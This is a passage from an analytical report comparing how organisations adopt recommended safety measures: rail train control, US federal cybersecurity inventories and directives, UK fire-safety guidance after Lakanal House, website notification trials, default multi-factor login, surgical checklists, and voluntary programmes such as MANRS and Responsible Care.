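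On 12 September 2008, a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, Congress passed and the president signed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals.

The regulator's estimates were no more favourable after the crash. In its 2010 rule, it estimated costs of up to $13.2 billion over 20 years and safety benefits of up to $674 million, a ratio of about twenty to one.

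By 2015 most railways were far behind. They warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals in January rather than break the law. That October, Congress moved the deadline to 2018, with two more years for railways that met certain conditions. Only five months earlier, a speeding Amtrak train had derailed in Philadelphia and killed eight people, which the system would have prevented. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the regulator announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of track that needed it.

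Poor advice explains more of this delay than it does of the delay in adopting most computer security measures. The NTSB has counted about 150 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented, with more than 300 deaths, or about six a year. If each life is worth $10 million, preventing those deaths would be worth $1.2 billion over 20 years, less than a tenth of the estimated cost. The system would also reduce injuries and damage and make traffic smoother, but these benefits would have to be worth more than nine times as much as the lives saved to cover the rest of the cost. Like the security experts Herley describes, the investigators do not have to pay for what they recommend.

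Railways also did not bear all the harm from accidents. Federal law capped the total that victims of one passenger train accident could recover at $200 million, and the companies paid exactly that after Chatsworth. The cap weakened their incentive to prevent rare disasters. However, the regulator tried to count everyone's losses and still estimated that the system's costs exceeded its benefits.

Some of the delay after 2008 occurred because railways were not yet able to do what the law required. Railways run trains on each other's tracks, so their equipment had to work together. They also had to obtain radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas, many of which needed federal approval. But railways had decades of warning, and they finished only when the law left them little choice. After two extensions, the deadline worked because a railway that missed it faced fines and inspectors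 could easily tell whether the system was running.

The 51 years between Darien and completion overstate how long railways resisted this particular system, because the satellite positioning that most of them now use did not exist in 1969. However, simpler equipment that stopped trains at red signals had existed since the 1920s, so a lack of technology justifies only part of the delay.

Rail safety may also be an unusually bad case. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's analysis, which found that the regulator had acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations. That is far below the NTSB's overall rate, though the count depends heavily on whether it includes recent recommendations that the regulator is still considering.

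### Inventories and zero trust in federal agencies

The 2002 inventory requirement covered federal agencies' major information systems. A 2020 law addressed newer equipment, such as networked building controls, environmental sensors and hospital machines. In January 2022, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered agencies to meet a set of zero trust goals by the end of September 2024. One goal was a complete inventory of the devices the government operates. In December 2023, OMB added detailed requirements for networked devices and set a September 2024 deadline for the first inventories.

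GAO checked the results two years after the deadline, in two audits that each cover 22 large civilian agencies. *Internet of Things* (2026) was published in September, and *Cybersecurity* (2026), on zero trust, in November.

| What GAO looked for | Agencies that had done it, of 22 |
| --- | --- |
| An inventory of networked devices | 15 |
| Work to keep that inventory up to date | 11 |
| All the required details about each device | 10 |
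| All three inventory requirements | 7 |
| A fully developed zero trust plan | 20 |
| A record of zero trust progress on all of its most important systems | 13 |
| All the zero trust guidance that GAO tested | 5 |

*Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) gives the more detailed zero trust results. The headline overstates the audit's findings, because the audit assessed plans and supporting records rather than working defences. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, fell short partly because it has no central plan, although its officials said they track progress across its many component agencies instead.

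Some of the gaps in the plans are serious. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to fully identify the "actors" on their networks, meaning the people and programs whose requests the departments are supposed to check. It also told Health and Human Services to identify its assets, which requires an inventory.

Agencies blamed limited staff and money, technical constraints and competing priorities. This supports the capability explanation, although an agency under audit has an incentive to ask for a bigger budget. The inventory results are more persuasive than the agencies' stated reasons. At least four of the 15 agencies that compiled a device inventory were not keeping it up to date, just as most agencies had stopped maintaining their year-2000 lists.

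Better tools have not solved the problem either. In 2012, the government began a programme that gives agencies software to monitor their networks continuously. Officials from 21 of 23 agencies later told GAO that they had not fully implemented the programme's network security and data protection functions. Several blamed a lack of guidance. Officials from seven agencies said they had to correct errors in the data by hand.

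Symbolic adoption also fits the finding that 20 agencies had a full plan but only 13 had recorded their progress toward zero trust on all of their most important systems. Plans are easier to show to Congress. OMB has also let its own effort slacken, since by September 2026 it had issued no device guidance for the fiscal year about to end. GAO recommended that OMB issue new guidance and oversee the agencies' work, and OMB did not comment. Ramoglou and colleagues ask whether policymakers mean what they say, and the question applies here because an understaffed agency will probably put off work that its overseer has stopped asking about.

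No agency had reported a waiver from the security rules for networked devices either. This may mean that every device they bought complied, but an agency without a complete inventory would struggle to know whether its devices did.

Hardly anyone has opposed these measures openly. Thirteen of the 17 agencies that received zero trust recommendations agreed with them, and the other four took no position. The Chatsworth crash ended the railways' delay, but no crash or court case has ended this one. The incentive explanation could account for the delay, since people can't switch to another agency when one loses their records.

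Hindsight distorts this history less than it distorts the other two. The law requires GAO to report on agencies' security regularly, so a failure wasn't the reason it picked these 22. But they are a poor guide to how companies behave, because agencies have fixed budgets and no competitors.

### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

On 3 July 2009, a fire in Lakanal House, a 14-storey block of flats in south London, killed six people, three of them children. The flames spread quickly up the outside of the building, and some of the victims had stayed in their flats as emergency operators advised.

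After the inquest in March 2013, the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to the communities secretary, Eric Pickles. She recommended that his department should:

- make its guidance on fire in building regulations clearer, particularly about how fire spreads over outside walls;
- publish national guidance on when residents should stay in their flats;
- encourage the owners of tall blocks to consider fitting sprinklers.

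A minister who receives such a letter must reply within 56 days but does not have to follow the advice. Pickles replied in May that the department would publish new building guidance in 2016–17, and left the decision about sprinklers to landlords. Members of Parliament with an interest in fire safety repeatedly wrote to ministers asking for faster action. The department had still not published the guidance by 14 June 2017, when fire spread up the plastic-filled cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people.

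Rewriting the guidance would have cost the government little. Sprinklers were more expensive, but the British Automatic Fire Sprinkler Association estimated that fitting them at Grenfell would have cost about £200,000, a small part of the roughly £9 million refurbishment. The opposition came mainly from a policy of cutting regulation. From 2013, a department that wanted to impose a new cost on business had to remove twice that cost from existing regulation. The Grenfell inquiry concluded in September 2024 that this policy had so dominated thinking in the department responsible for the guidance that officials delayed or disregarded matters of life and death.

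The incentive explanation fits well. Ministers got credit for cutting rules, while tenants in tower blocks bore the danger and had little influence. Southwark council, which owned Lakanal House, pleaded guilty to fire safety offences in 2017, more than seven years after the fire, and the court fined it £270,000. A fine of that size would hardly sway a landlord deciding whether to pay for precautions in dozens of tower blocks.

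Some evidence also suggests symbolic adoption. Pickles's reply met the legal duty, and later ministers could cite the promised review when critics complained. Lack of capability is a weaker excuse. The inquiry found that the department had relied too heavily on one fairly junior official, but the department chose to do so and could have assigned more people.

The link between the two fires is less simple than it looks in hindsight. Builders finished Grenfell's refurbishment in 2016, so guidance published in 2016–17, as planned, would have come too late for the tower. A revision within a year of the coroner's letter might have helped. But the inquiry also found that manufacturers had deliberately misled the market about how their products behaved in fire, and that the people responsible for the refurbishment did not understand the rules properly, so clearer guidance might not have stopped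 them.

The link between the Lakanal House and Grenfell fires is stronger in the case of the London Fire Brigade. The coroner had also written to the brigade about training its staff to recognise fires that spread unusually. For almost two hours at Grenfell, the brigade kept telling residents to stay in their flats, and the inquiry found that it had failed to learn enough from Lakanal House.

Coroners in England and Wales send several hundred of these letters a year, and most never become famous, so the Lakanal House case can't show how often ignoring one is dangerous. Ministers in 2013 also knew that fire deaths had been falling for years, which made the matter look less urgent than it does now.

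Britain has since changed some of the rules. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall, and in 2020 it lowered the height at which new blocks of flats in England need sprinklers from 30 metres to 11. The Grenfell inquiry later called for a public record of the recommendations that coroners, inquiries and parliamentary committees make to the government, showing what it has done about each one or why it refused. In February 2025 the government agreed to keep such a record for public inquiries.

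Such a record would have helped only a little after Lakanal House, because for four years the entry on building guidance could truthfully have read "accepted, new version due in 2016–17". GAO's auditors also ask for proof and report to Congress, which controls the agencies' money.

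## Experiments and rule changes that tried to raise adoption

The records of GAO and the NTSB show how often organisations follow advice, but not what they would have done without it. An agency that removed old accounts after an audit might have removed them anyway. Researchers can measure the effect of advice by giving it to some organisations, withholding it from similar ones, and comparing the two groups.

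Several teams have run randomised experiments with the owners of faulty websites and networks. Governments and software companies have also made changes large enough to learn from, although they didn't choose at random whom to include. If organisations neglect a measure because they don't know they have a problem, telling them should be enough. If they know but bear little of the harm, a penalty should work better. If they lack the time or skill, having someone else do the work should help most.

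### Telling owners about a flaw

For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues emailed thousands of network operators about faults they had found by scanning the internet. Some operators had left industrial control systems open to anyone online. Others had firewalls that blocked traffic to their older internet addresses but allowed the same traffic to their newer ones. Others ran servers that attackers were using to flood strangers' websites with traffic.

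The most effective message was a detailed email sent directly to the operator. After two weeks, operators who received it were 2.4 times as likely as the comparison group to have fixed a firewall, and three times as likely to have closed off a control system. But at most 18% had acted, about 11 percentage points more than without a message. Even this figure is generous, because an operator with 50 faulty machines counted as having acted after fixing one. A second email a month later made no measurable difference.

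None of the messages had a measurable effect on the servers that attackers were using against other people. The incentive explanation predicts this, because the owners of these servers, like the computer owner in Varian's example, suffer little while strangers suffer a lot. But earlier campaigns had already warned many of these operators, and attackers were already using their servers, so the operators may just have been unusually inattentive.

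*Hey, You Have a Problem*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, describes a larger trial in early 2016 with 44,790 websites, most of which used WordPress, a popular program for building websites. The researchers divided the sites at random into five equal groups. For four of the groups, they sent reports to standard mailboxes such as "webmaster", to the people who had registered the sites' names, to hosting companies, or to national security teams and similar go-betweens. They told the fifth group nothing until the trial was over.

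| Type of flaw | Sites | Fixed after a month without a report | Fixed after a month with a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known flaws in WordPress, with an update available | 43,865 | 23.3% | 25.8% |
| Previously unknown flaws on popular sites | 925 | 2.2% | 12.6% |

Most of the reports probably never reached anyone who could act on them. Stock and colleagues could confirm delivery of only 5.8%. When an owner did read the report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. If 40% of the confirmed recipients fixed their sites, only 2.3% of all the sites they tried to notify would be fixed as a result. The trial is therefore a good test of mass emails, but it provides only weak evidence about what owners do once they know about a flaw. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contact details for so many owners as a challenge for researchers.

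Reports did more good when the owner didn't already know about the flaw. This was partly because popular sites were easier to reach. The researchers confirmed delivery through standard mailboxes to 22% of the popular sites but only 4% of the WordPress sites. One supplier also fixed a shared component on nine of the notified sites at once, and without those the 12.6% would be about 11%. But the WordPress owners could already have installed an update, and one more email was unlikely to change the habits of those who hadn't. Least privilege and asset inventories are also old advice, so another reminder about them would probably achieve as little.

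### Letters that mention the law

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, tested whether mentioning the law helps get website owners to fix a problem. In 2019 they wrote to the owners of German websites that used Google Analytics, a tool for studying a site's visitors, without a setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. German regulators considered this a breach of European data protection law. Owners could fix it with a small change, and the researchers could check from outside whether they had. The trial covered 4,754 sites.

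The researchers sent owners a letter or an email from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. The message said only that the fault harmed visitors' privacy, that it broke the law, or that it broke the law and could bring a fine of up to 4% of annual turnover. The researchers randomly assigned the combinations of delivery method, sender and message, and sent nothing to a control group. The results below date from four to five weeks later, before any reminders, and combine all senders and both delivery methods.

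| What the message said | Owners who had corrected the fault |
| --- | --- |
| No message | 7% |
| The fault harms visitors' privacy | 30% |
| The fault breaks the law | 43% |
| The fault breaks the law and could bring a fine | 50% |

After a reminder, 56.6% of the notified owners had corrected the fault within two months, compared with 9.2% of the control group. The best combination, a letter from the law group that mentioned a fine, had a correction rate of 76.3%, compared with 33.9% for an email from the computer scientists about privacy. All the law group's reminder letters mistakenly mentioned the fine, which makes some comparisons of the final results harder to interpret but doesn't affect those in the table.

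The privacy message added 23 percentage points, and mentioning the law and the fine added about 20 more. Information alone had a much larger effect here than in the 2016 trials. One likely reason is that most messages were delivered. Three researchers had visited every site and copied out the contact details by hand, and only about one message in twenty bounced. Another is that the fault was easy to correct, whereas trimming a firm's access rights takes far longer. Among owners who complied after using the researchers' online checking tool, a quarter did so within about three minutes of their first test and half within just over two hours.

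The legal risk existed before the letters went out, so the letters changed the owners' awareness of their incentives but not the incentives themselves. The result therefore supports the incentive explanation only if owners know what they stand to lose, and many evidently did not. German owners also had a particular reason to worry, because competitors could send them a formal warning and charge them for it.

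The owners' answers to a later survey also support the capability explanation. Almost one in five had not known that their site used Google Analytics, so part of the problem was that owners had no record of what their sites ran. Of the 54 who explained why they had not corrected the fault, 20 said they did not know how and 12 said it was not a priority. Some owners offered the researchers their web server login details so that the researchers could make the change.

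Seven months after the trial, only 3.5% of the sites that had complied were non-compliant again. A setting usually stays as the owner left it, whereas a list of devices has to be updated as the devices change.

In *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues studied the harsher measure of cutting customers off from the internet until they fixed their vulnerable servers. Of these customers, 87% fixed their servers, compared with 76% of those who only received an email. But more than half of the customers who received no notification also stopped being vulnerable, partly because many such servers are online only briefly. The penalty was also milder than it sounds, because disconnected customers could restore their own access.

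### Orders with deadlines

In November 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* created the catalogue of exploited flaws and required federal civilian agencies to fix each one by a set date. Since early 2022 the usual deadline has been three weeks, with one week for some urgent flaws. Companies can use the catalogue but don't have to meet the deadlines, so they provide a rough comparison group.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) compared agencies subject to the order with other organisations, using internet scans by Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. On average, agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws by the deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Even under the order, agencies fixed only 53.6% of critical flaws with a one-week deadline on time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations.

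The directive may not have caused all of this difference. An earlier order already covered flaws in agencies' internet-facing systems. Agencies are also larger than most organisations, and Edwards found that larger organisations fix flaws faster. A comparison of the same agencies before and after the directive would have been more convincing. Still, the directive seems a better explanation than general carefulness in government, because the government sector as a whole, including states and cities, was slow to fix flaws.

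The scans covered only about a fifth of the catalogue, and only flaws visible from the internet. CISA also scans agencies from outside, so an agency that mainly wanted to look compliant would fix those flaws first. The figures can't show whether agencies fixed flaws deeper inside their networks as promptly. CISA cannot fine other agencies, so any effect of the order probably came from a clear deadline and an overseer that could see whether they had met it.

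The catalogue may also have helped organisations that had no duty to use it. The median critical flaw in the catalogue was fixed 2.6 times as fast as the median critical flaw outside it, though there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Attacks and press coverage also draw attention to listed flaws, so the catalogue accounts for only part of the difference.

In October 2022, CISA ordered agencies to find their devices as well. From April 2023, they had to search their networks automatically every seven days and check those devices for known flaws every 14 days. Frequent searches are a sensible way to keep device lists current, because the agency no longer relies on employees to report each change. The order's effect is hard to measure because outsiders can't see how complete an agency's internal list is. But most of the agencies in GAO's 2026 audit had not fully met the separate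 White House order to list networked devices, so orders alone have evidently not been enough.

CISA (2026) replaced the 2021 directive in June with one that sets deadlines according to risk. A flaw is more urgent if the device is exposed to the internet, or if attackers already use the flaw, can automate the attack or would gain a lot of control from it. The most dangerous flaws have a three-day deadline, according to *CISA BOD 26-04*, a guide by Tenable, which sells scanning software. Agencies may leave some low-risk flaws until a system's next major upgrade, ExecutiveGov reported. CISA has thus partly conceded the poor-advice explanation by accepting that some flaws aren't worth the effort of fixing promptly. The new directive also requires agencies to identify and tag all the devices they manage, less than four years after CISA told them to find those devices.

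### Protection switched on by default

A software company that can switch on a protection for its customers doesn't have to persuade them to use it. Google introduced a second login step for its accounts in 2011, but in January 2018 a Google engineer said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In late 2021 the company began switching it on without being asked. By February 2022 it had done this for more than 150 million people and also enrolled over two million YouTube creators. Google reported that the number of compromised accounts among these users had fallen by half.

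This figure measures harm, whereas the notification trials measured only whether owners fixed a fault. But Google did not publish the details of its comparison, and it began with accounts that already had a backup way to sign in, whose owners were probably more careful than average. The fall is also much smaller than the 99% reduction in risk that Microsoft found in its study of multi-factor authentication. Some criminals avoid the login, for example by stealing the small file that keeps a browser signed in, and a second login step does little to stop them.

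Microsoft began turning on a similar set of protections for new business customers in October 2019 and extended them to many existing customers from 2022. It said organisations with these defaults suffered 80% less compromise than its customers as a whole. Other differences between the two groups may explain part of this gap. New customers tend to be small, and firms with old or complicated systems had more reason to turn the defaults off.

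The success of defaults is hard to attribute to one explanation. Defaults save users from having to learn how to set up a protection, which fits the capability explanation. They also help users who knew how but saw too little benefit in bothering, which is closer to Herley's account. In both cases, a user now has to make an effort only to get less protection.

Defaults work best for measures that are the same for everyone. Microsoft could require a second login step from all 60 of the office firm's administrators overnight, but it can't know which of them needs to read the salary files. The closest equivalent for least privilege is to give each new program no rights until somebody grants them. This would have made it harder to give hundreds of cloud programs full access without thinking, although a developer in a hurry could still grant everything.

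### The surgical checklist

Surgery shows the risk of requiring a good practice and then trusting reports that people follow it. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other improvements during the same months may have contributed. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them.

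Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared death and complication rates at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily have produced it.

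Defenders of the checklist replied that the hospitals had not really used it. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, made this argument in an editorial published alongside the Ontario study. Observers found this problem at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance. In the 142 operations they watched, teams performed an average of four of the 13 checks due before the first cut. But Urbach and colleagues had no such observations for Ontario, so nobody knows how accurate the hospitals' reports were. Defenders of almost any measure can also blame poor implementation when it fails, so the argument is hard to disprove without watching what people do.

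The other reply is that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its results were consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. Judging by that range, a study of this size would miss a true fall of 10% about six times in ten. If the observed fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify a few minutes of checking. But the study was large enough to show that a fall like the one in the eight hospitals, where the death rate almost halved, was very unlikely.

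The best test of the checklist itself was in Norway, where Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order, so that specialties still waiting could serve as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the fall in deaths could have been chance. The checklist therefore seems to help when a hospital introduces it carefully, but Ontario's experience suggests that requiring hospitals to report its use achieves much less.

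### Whether requiring a measure reduces risk

| What changed | What the study measured | Without the change | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report about known website flaws | Sites fixed in a month | 23.3% | 25.8% |
| Report about unknown website flaws | Sites fixed in a month | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Message about privacy | Owners who corrected a setting in about a month | 7% | 30% |
| Message about the law and a fine | Owners who corrected a setting in about a month | 7% | 50% |
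| Binding one-week deadline | Critical flaws fixed on time | 34.2% | 53.6% |
| Second login step by default | Compromised accounts | Not published | Half as many |
| Required reporting of checklist use | Deaths after surgery | 0.71% | 0.65% |

These figures do not show that a legal letter works better than a binding order, because the letter concerned one small setting, while an agency may have to test an update on many machines before installing it. Also, only the figures for messages to website owners come from randomised trials. Comparisons within a single trial are more reliable, and they suggest that reaching the right person matters at least as much as mentioning a fine.

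Woods and Seymour argue that laws requiring specific precautions are unlikely to reduce risk. Google's experience counts against this as a general claim, because the company imposed one specific precaution on millions of people and reported far fewer break-ins. Ontario's experience supports a narrower claim, that such laws are unlikely to reduce risk when organisations report their own compliance and nobody watches what they do. The 2021 directive falls between the two. Agencies probably fixed more flaws because of it, and outsiders could check many of the fixes, but Edwards did not measure whether the agencies suffered fewer breaches.

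A government can't directly change the login systems of thousands of firms, as Google could with its own. But it could require the much smaller number of companies that make business software to turn on a second login step by default. Inspectors could then test those products instead of relying on each customer's answers to a form.

A government could also learn more from a new rule by phasing it in across industries in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the checklist. Researchers could then compare insurance claims in industries already under the rule with claims in those still waiting. The 2021 directive took effect at all federal civilian agencies on the same day, which ruled out such a comparison.

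## Voluntary programmes whose members' conduct was measured

AI companies made their safety promises voluntarily, whereas CISA can order federal agencies to fix a flaw and Google can change its own login page. Companies in other industries have also made voluntary promises, and in a few cases outsiders have measured whether the companies kept them.

Internet network operators who signed a pact against false routing information mostly did what it required, and did so more often than operators outside the pact. By contrast, American chemical companies that joined a safety programme after the Bhopal disaster polluted more than comparable companies that stayed out. Because joining is voluntary, these differences may come from who joins rather than from any effect of joining. Economists call this problem self-selection.

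### False routes and the pact against them

The internet consists of more than 70,000 separate networks, and data often crosses several of them on its way to a bank's website. A false route can divert it as follows:

1. The bank's network announces to its neighbours that it can deliver data to a certain block of internet addresses.
2. The neighbours pass the announcement on, until networks everywhere know a route to the bank.
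3. Another network announces the same block, by mistake or to steal the traffic. The routing system has no built-in way to check whose block it is.
4. Networks that accept the false announcement send the bank's traffic to the wrong place, where someone may discard it, read it or impersonate the bank.

A false routing announcement can reach 90% of the internet in less than two minutes, according to *Understanding Route Origin Validation (ROV) Deployment in the Real World* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In October 2021, one network announced 3,786 address blocks that conflicted with those announced by 972 other networks in 42 countries.

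A group of operators started the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in 2014. Internet providers that join must register their own address blocks in a public database, so that others can recognise a false announcement. They must also block false announcements from their customers and keep their contact details up to date. A fourth measure, blocking data with a forged sender address, is optional for internet providers but compulsory for cloud and content-delivery companies.

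### What members did about routes

*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) checked compliance with MANRS, a voluntary routing-security pact, using public data on route announcements instead of members' own reports. In May 2022, 95% of the internet providers' networks in the pact met the registration rule, which requires valid records for at least 90% of the address blocks a network announces. Over 83% of members met the filtering rule, meaning they passed on no customer announcements that contradicted the registration records.

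The 83% includes 359 networks that had no customers' announcements to pass on. Without them, the figure falls to 69%. None of the 24 largest members fully complied, but the standard was strict, since one bad announcement among thousands counted as a failure. The median large member passed on only 2.5% bad announcements, and no large member passed on more than 15%, while the worst large non-member passed on 41%.

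Measured conformance depends heavily on what is counted, as APNIC's *Studying the conformance of MANRS members* (2023) shows in an update to November 2022. About 15% of members' networks failed the filtering rule. These included most of the large networks, so they carried 96.7% of the address space that members passed on, but only 1.5% of that space had incorrect records.

Members also did better than non-members of similar size. The table shows how many networks had a valid record for every address block they announced. The records are from the newer and more reliable of the two kinds of database, in which address holders sign their entries cryptographically.

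| Size of network | Members | Non-members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small (up to 2 customer networks) | About 60% | About 25% |
| Medium (3 to 180) | 41.5% | 23.8% |
| Large (over 180) | 12.5% | 5.9% |

The difference in filtering was less consistent. About 35% of ordinary routes were more likely to pass through members than through non-members, but only 14% of false routes were, so members as a group were evidently stopping some false routes. Among medium-sized networks, however, 91% of members and 92% of non-members passed on no announcements that contradicted the signed records.

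Self-selection could explain much of the difference in registration. Suppose that 270 of 1,000 small networks already have complete records, and that 45 of those 270 join the pact, along with 30 of the other 730. Then 60% of members have complete records, compared with 24% of non-members, even though joining changed nothing. This is almost exactly the gap that Du and colleagues found, and it requires only that networks with complete records be about four times as likely to join as the others.

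Some of the members' progress came from who joined. The share of members' address space with signed records rose sharply after 2020, when the pact opened a programme for cloud and content-delivery companies and brought in heavy users of these records such as Amazon and Cloudflare. Non-members were also registering more. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that by May 2024 signed records covered more than half of all routes worldwide and 71% for participants in the pact. In November 2022 the figures, measured by address space instead of routes, were 39% and 60%. Members' lead therefore stayed at about 20 points while everyone improved. MANRS's *Recap* (2025) reports 53% fewer routing incidents over two years, but the drop can't all be credited to the pact, because signed records were also spreading fast outside it.

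### Why operators don't filter

Qin and colleagues looked for networks that had passed on false routes in June 2022. Of the 895 they found that had customers, 61.3% had accepted false routes from at least one customer, which breaks the MANRS filtering rule. The researchers included only networks that had passed on a false route, whether or not they belonged to MANRS, so this figure isn't an estimate of how many members break the rule.

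They then divided the networks at random into seven groups and sent notices to six. Within 55 days, filtering had started at 8% of the networks that received nothing, 11% of those that received a plain notice, and 4% of those told that most MANRS participants had promised to filter. None of these differences was statistically significant. Only about 4% of the emails bounced, so wrong addresses explain little of the low response here, although they may explain much of the failure of the 2016 website trial.

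In a survey with 82 responses from operators, 44% said they lacked the time to set up checks on so many connections, and 16% said their equipment couldn't do it. Another 23% said that some customers didn't want their announcements dropped. Those customers pay the operator for their connection, while most of the networks that a filter protects pay it nothing. The answers therefore give some support to both the capability and incentive explanations.

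The rule may also be imperfect. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, a network that could filter only some of its connections stopped more false routes by checking those from its internet suppliers than by checking those from its customers. Filtering suppliers also avoided quarrels with paying customers. However, few operators gave this as a reason for ignoring the rule. Only about 10% doubted that this kind of filtering worked.

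### Forged sender addresses

Every packet of data carries a sender's address, which the sending computer can falsify. An attacker can put a victim's address on many small requests to servers, whose larger replies then flood the victim. The attacker's network could prevent this by discarding outgoing packets whose sender address doesn't belong to that network. But Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) point out in *SAVing the Internet* that the network's operator would bear the cost while the rest of the internet got the benefits.

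Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, used a program that volunteers ran on their own computers to try to send forged packets. In August 2019, 159 of the 205 organisations in MANRS stated on its website that they were committed to blocking such packets. The researchers had two kinds of test from members' networks over the previous year:

- In tests that members had probably run on themselves, 11% of 99 networks let forged packets out.
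- In tests more like those a visitor would run, 25% of 108 networks did.

For networks in general, the figure was 22%. The 25% is based on only 108 networks and could be off by about eight points in either direction, so members may have been slightly better or worse than average. Any lead they had was much smaller than their lead in registration.

The difference between 11% and 25% looks like symbolic adoption, since applicants to the pact had to submit a test result but could choose where to run the test. It could also come from honest mistakes. Operators told the researchers that they thought they had blocked forged packets but had not checked every part of their network. New equipment usually arrives with the block switched off, so an upgrade can open a gap without anyone noticing.

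Another of their findings also fits poorly with the incentive explanation. Operators can protect their own networks by rejecting packets that arrive from outside with a forged internal address. If self-interest were decisive, they should do this more often than they block outgoing forgeries. Yet at least two-thirds of the tested networks let such packets in, while about a quarter let forged packets out. Many operators may not have considered incoming packets because the standard advice had concerned outgoing ones for nearly 20 years.

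Newer evidence is no more favourable to members. *Martians Among Us* (2025) identified 6,922 networks that in 2023 carried packets with addresses that should never appear on the public internet. Of these, 359 belonged to the pact's members, including 124 already known not to block forged addresses. The pact had about 930 member networks at the end of 2022, so 359 is a large share, but members are often large networks that carry other people's traffic, which gives them more chances to be caught.

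### Naming the members who fell short

Public reports seem to have done more than private notices to get networks to block forged packets. Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private notices between 2016 and 2018. In April 2018 they also began sending monthly emails to groups of network operators, listing the networks that had failed to block forged packets and those that had fixed the problem. The number of networks they saw fixing it rose from about 11 a month to 21, and did not drop when the private notices stopped. This was not a randomised trial, and in Brazil, where many of the fixes occurred, operators were also receiving training.

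For years, the organisers of MANRS kept members' individual results from the public, hoping that peer pressure would work without public shaming. The Register (2019) reported that the public could see results only by country, while members could see one another's individual reports. From April 2022 the organisers also sent each operator a private monthly report. But of five large operators that replied to Du and colleagues, two didn't know the reports existed and three wanted more practical detail.

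In 2023 MANRS announced that, starting in July, it would publish members' scores for every measure except filtering, which would follow later. It now labels operators as ready, aspiring or lagging. A useful next study would compare how members' blocking of forged addresses changed after that July with the trend among non-members, because publication let outsiders see the scores without changing the cost of the work.

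Members are less enthusiastic about penalties. In early 2026 MANRS asked its community whether participants that don't comply should be allowed to leave or stay listed with possible bad publicity, or be suspended if they don't fix the problem within a grace period. MANRS's *Community Survey Results* reports a slight preference for the first option, though respondents also wanted clearer rules and stronger audits. Only 38 people answered. Expelling members would make the pact more trustworthy but smaller, and its organisers want it to be a minimum standard for most networks. It has grown from 13 operators to more than 1,300 participants, according to MANRS (2026).

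Companies can also refuse to make a promise that outsiders could check. In 2012 American internet providers helped write a voluntary code on fighting networks of hijacked computers. Luckie and colleagues report that the providers refused when the Federal Communications Commission asked them to state publicly whether they would follow the code, and that this made it impossible to tell whether it worked.

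### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies harmed the reputations of careful ones, which could do little about it alone.

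In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much, so a company could satisfy it by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper.

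Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox thought that companies with poor records might join to hide among better ones, and that any member might adopt the codes on paper without following them. Membership could also protect a company after an accident, because the company could cite the codes as evidence that it had not been negligent. Meyer and Rowan's No Smoking sign protects a building's owner in the same way.

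American plants had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, and these reports were public. King and Lenox used them to compare how fast members' and non-members' plants reduced pollution. In their first analysis, members improved more slowly. The programme may have made companies complacent, or companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have been more likely to join.

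Their second analysis dealt with lasting differences between plants by comparing each plant with itself as its membership changed. It found no statistically significant effect. But few plants changed status, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. The figures for changes in output were also poor. A plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*

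### Separating joining from its effects

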